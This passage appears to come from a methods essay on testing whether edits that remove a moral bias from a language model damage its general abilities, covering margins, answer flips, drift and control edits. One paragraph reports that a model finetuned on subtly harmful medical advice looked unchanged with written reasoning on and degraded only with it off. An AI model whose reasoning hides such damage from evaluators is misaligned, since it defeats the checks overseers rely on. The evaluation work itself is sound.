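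Both models must answer the same questions. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the same questions are usually hard for both models, so comparing results question by question removes much of the noise. By Singh's figures, ruling out a 2-point change on MMLU takes 2,164 questions with this pairing and 7,727 without it. Miller also recommends sampling several answers to each question. In his example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

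### Choosing the margin, and passing more than one test

An engineer who picks the margin after seeing the results can always find one that the edit passes. *PRISM* (2026), which studies changes to the activations of models that use software tools, reports that its results fall within 7 points either way. It also reports that the margin came from a reviewer after the outcomes were known, and it describes the analysis as exploratory. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

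Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data can support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example with 100 questions, that margin would be about 9 points, which most readers would find useless. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) works out when a margin chosen after seeing the data is statistically valid. Even with a valid margin, whether a 3-point loss in following instructions is acceptable depends on what people use the model for.

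Each important ability needs its own test, because a gain in one can cancel a loss in another in an average. But a harmless edit that has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 13,400 questions per test instead of 6,200. An engineer could reasonably accept a 2-point margin on most tests, which requires a quarter as many questions, and keep the stricter margin for the few most important abilities.

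The layer patch would have difficulty passing with either margin. It lowered the MMLU scores of Llama and Gemma by 3.74 and 2.27 points, and a measured loss larger than the margin fails no matter how many questions the test contains. Llama lost only 0.65 points on TruthfulQA, but if the patch changed whether one answer in ten was correct, the data can't rule out a true loss of almost 2.5 points. This estimate is rough because the benchmark probably gave partial credit, since the reported scores aren't whole multiples of 1/817.

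### Equal scores, different answers

Even a precise score can miss changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and an edit makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. The score is still 70%, but a tenth of the answers have changed between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes flips.

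Researchers compared compressed and original versions of Llama-2 and Yi chatbots with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Six compression methods changed accuracy by at most 2 points across seven tests, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Answers flipped more often on questions that need several steps. Two of the methods flipped 12% to 30% of answers on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 2% to 4% on trivia.

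Dutta's team found that models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those answers more easily. This helps explain why gains and losses balance so well. In one compressed version of Llama-2-70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became correct.

Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons between models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters and their compressed versions. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, an MMLU subject with 198 questions, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% went from wrong to right. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that a much smaller intervention, adding irrelevant text to the prompt, also changes answers in ways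 the overall score doesn't show.

An edit can flip answers between right and wrong without making the model worse overall, so it matters which answers changed. Suppose the model loses 50 correct answers and gains 50 others. If the lost answers were all about people's intentions and the gained ones were about geography, the edit did serious damage that the total score doesn't show. If both sets are a random mixture, most users would never notice. The engineer should therefore publish the answers to individual questions, sorted by topic.

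Some answers would flip without any edit. A model that answers a borderline question correctly 90% of the time will give one right and one wrong answer in 18% of pairs of runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unedited model and should find no difference beyond noise. Restarting the system or grouping the questions differently can also flip answers, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) discusses a way of reporting compression effects that subtracts these flips. Only flips beyond this background level count as collateral change from the edit.

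### The tests and what each would catch

Tests that require **long written reasoning** can reveal damage that short questions miss, because small drops in per-step accuracy compound. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%, accuracy on one-step questions falls by half a percentage point. On a 50-step task where any error spoils the answer, accuracy falls from 78% to 61%.

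The engineer should run the tests both with and without written reasoning, because reasoning can hide a change. Kaplan finetuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved no differently from one trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share rose. Tests of an edit to the Knobe gap could mislead in the same way if the gap or the damage appeared only when the model answered without reasoning. The two models Kaplan studied had 8 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

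Instruction following needs its own test because exam scores are a poor guide to it. The scoring program has to stay the same before and after the edit. Singh raised an unchanged model's mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6%, far more than any plausible margin, just by changing how the program picked out the final answer.

**Drift on neutral prompts**, such as requests for recipes or emails, can expose changes that have not yet affected any score. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

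D = Σ p × ln(p / q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the original and edited models give each possible next token. If the original gives two words 90% and 10% and the edited model gives them 60% and 40%, the favourite word is the same, but D is 0.23. Identical probabilities give zero. Dutta's team found that the average divergence on MMLU closely tracked the number of flips.

It is hard to say how much drift is tolerable, so the engineer needs known amounts of damage for comparison. A test that misses known damage can't show that an edited model is unharmed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) describes such a check, using two deliberately degraded versions of a model. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, though their sizes differed from the predictions by about a factor of two.

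**Abilities close to the edit** deserve the most attention. For the Knobe gap, they include:

- *Inferring intentions.* An edited model should still distinguish Bill, who is indifferent to the deaths, from someone who releases the gadget in order to cause them.
- *Legal intent.* Some offences require only that the defendant knew the harm would follow, and others require that the harm was the aim. Given each definition in turn, the model should find that Bill meets the first and not the second. An edit that simply lowers every rating of harmful acts could make it miss the first.
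- *Causal blame.* Suppose two parked cars together block an ambulance, and only one driver had permission to park. Since moral judgements also affect causal ones, the model should still predict which driver people will call the cause.
- *Predicting human judgements.* The edited model should still predict the jurors' answers about the chairman, whatever its own verdict is.

These tests could use numerical ratings, which need fewer items than right-or-wrong questions. For example, the engineer could measure how far the model's predictions are from people's average ratings on a scale of 0 to 10. If the edit's effect on that error has a standard deviation of 1 point across scenarios, 200 scenarios can rule out an average increase in error of about 0.18 points.

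Editing a model's moral judgements may also affect its other judgements. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* located the attention heads that most affected moral answers in 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Removing those heads weakened judgements about prudence, manners, artistic quality and evidence about as much as it weakened moral ones. An engineer who edits such heads should therefore also test whether the model can still recognise a risky shortcut or a poorly supported conclusion. These judgements matter to general reasoning, and a benchmark of academic facts could easily miss a change in them.

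**Other moral biases** can grow while the targeted one shrinks, so each needs a separate score. An edit that makes a model reluctant to call harm intentional might also make it answer "no" more often, increasing its yes–no bias. In Kaplan's preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the clearest shifts were in two of them, but the overall score didn't change. Testers should also argue with the model's answers to see whether it abandons them. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models abandoned correct answers about moral disputes and professional law more readily than correct answers in mathematics, so a test made up mostly of mathematics could miss this instability.

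### Controls on the edit itself

A **random edit of equal size** shows how much of the result depends on which parts of the model are edited. When *Disambiguating Moral Circuits* removed its selected heads, the difference between the models' judgements of acceptable and unacceptable acts shrank by 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads shrank it by only 1% to 3%, so the choice of heads mattered.

For a layer patch, the engineer could add a random vector of the same length as the difference between the pretrained and finetuned streams as a control. This control may be too easy to pass, since random directions did very little in Ong's steering experiment. For a stricter control, the engineer could patch in activations from another finetuned version of the same model with a similar Knobe gap. If that patch does as much damage as the pretrained one, the damage probably comes from mixing two models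 rather than from removing the bias.

The engineer must test the edit on **scenarios that were not used to choose it**. Suppose patching any one of 32 layers leaves a true Knobe gap of 0.5, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. There is then about an 80% chance that at least one layer's measured gap will be within 0.05 of zero. Choosing that layer and reporting its measured gap would make a partial reduction look complete. The engineer could use half of the scenarios to choose the layer and the other half to measure the result.

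A measured gap of zero also needs a confidence interval if it is used to show that there is no difference. If ratings vary between stories with a standard deviation of 2 points, a measured gap of zero from 40 harmful and 40 helpful stories is compatible with a true gap of about 0.7. Asking the model each question hundreds more times would do little to reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of stories. Using four times as many stories would halve it.

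**Reworded prompts** check that the edit affects the judgement and not just the response to one wording. Kaplan wrote six versions of most questions, but answers to six wordings of one story aren't independent. If those answers have a correlation of 0.8, then 80 stories in six wordings give 480 answers but only about as much information as 96 independent ones. Miller found that ignoring this grouping can make the standard error three times too small, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a non-inferiority test that accounts for it.

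Testing several edit strengths shows how much ability is lost with each further reduction in the bias. An engineer could remove a quarter, half or all of the difference between the finetuned and pretrained residual streams at a layer. If the half-strength patch removes most of the bias and leaves instruction following intact, the full patch is a poor choice. Engineers can also use these results to compare how much ability different methods lose for the same reduction in bias.

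Finding out how much of the finetuning the edit has undone requires comparing the edited model with the unedited models from before and after finetuning. This comparison is needed, for example, to interpret the layer patch's effect on MMLU.

### What two moral edits have shown so far

Among the moral edits, the layer patch and the steering between ethical theories have the most relevant checks, which cover different parts of this test battery.

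| Test | Raimondi and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning | No | School mathematics |
| Instruction following | No | Answer format only |
| Scenarios not used to choose the edit | No | Yes, 495 dilemmas |
| Reworded prompts | No | One alternative question |
| Several strengths | No | Yes, 11 settings |
| Unedited models of both stages | Yes | Finetuned version only |

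Neither team set a limit in advance on how much general ability the model could lose. Raimondi's team also didn't test a random patch, neutral prompts, other moral biases or abilities closely related to intentionality judgements.

Yuan's team compared their method with other deliberate forms of steering. This comparison can show that their method controls the model better than the others, but not what a random edit of the same size would do. Their tests of general ability did not include inferring intentions or predicting people's judgements.

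They repeated the steering of Llama-2 on a second collection, DailyDilemmas, recalculating the steering directions from 1,160 of the new dilemmas and testing on another 200. With a target of 40% utilitarian, the measured figure was 40.7% on the original dilemmas but 22.7% on the new ones. Steering that hits its target on one set of dilemmas can therefore miss it on another, even after the directions are recalculated.

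### What would count as clean separation

Before making the edit, an engineer could commit to calling the separation clean only if all of these hold:

1. On new stories and wordings, the interval for the remaining Knobe gap lies within a narrow band around zero, and the model's ratings still vary sensibly from story to story.
2. Every general test rules out a loss larger than its margin, with and without written reasoning.
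3. The nearby abilities and the other moral biases stay within limits of their own.
4. Flips and drift on neutral prompts exceed the difference between two unedited runs by no more than a stated amount.
5. A random edit of the same size leaves most of the gap in place.

Passing these tests would show that one edit to one model affected moral bias separately from general reasoning. To support a claim about finetuned models in general, the same procedure would have to work in several model families without the engineer adjusting the margins for each family.

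An edit fails if the interval for a loss lies entirely above the margin, as in the row from 1.3 to 2.9 points. If the interval includes the margin, the result is undecided and the engineer needs more test questions. A failure rules out only that edit, since another method might remove the bias without the loss. The evidence that the bias can't be separated from general ability would be stronger if several different methods all damaged the same ability whenever they removed the gap, while random edits of the same size did not. If that ability were predicting what jurors will say, for example, the model probably uses some of the same computation to reach its verdict and to understand people.

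No finite set of tests can prove that nothing else changed. Suppose an engineer checks 6,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no harmful changes. With 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar prompts could give 500 harmful answers a day. This limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample, and narrow training has changed models' answers on subjects far from the training data.

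An engineer can prove that the edited model behaves exactly as before only on prompts where the edit is inactive. For example, if a detector turns on the steering only for moral questions, answers to algebra problems stay the same unless the detector switches on by mistake. The engineer then has to test how often that happens, and run the full battery of tests on prompts where the edit is active.
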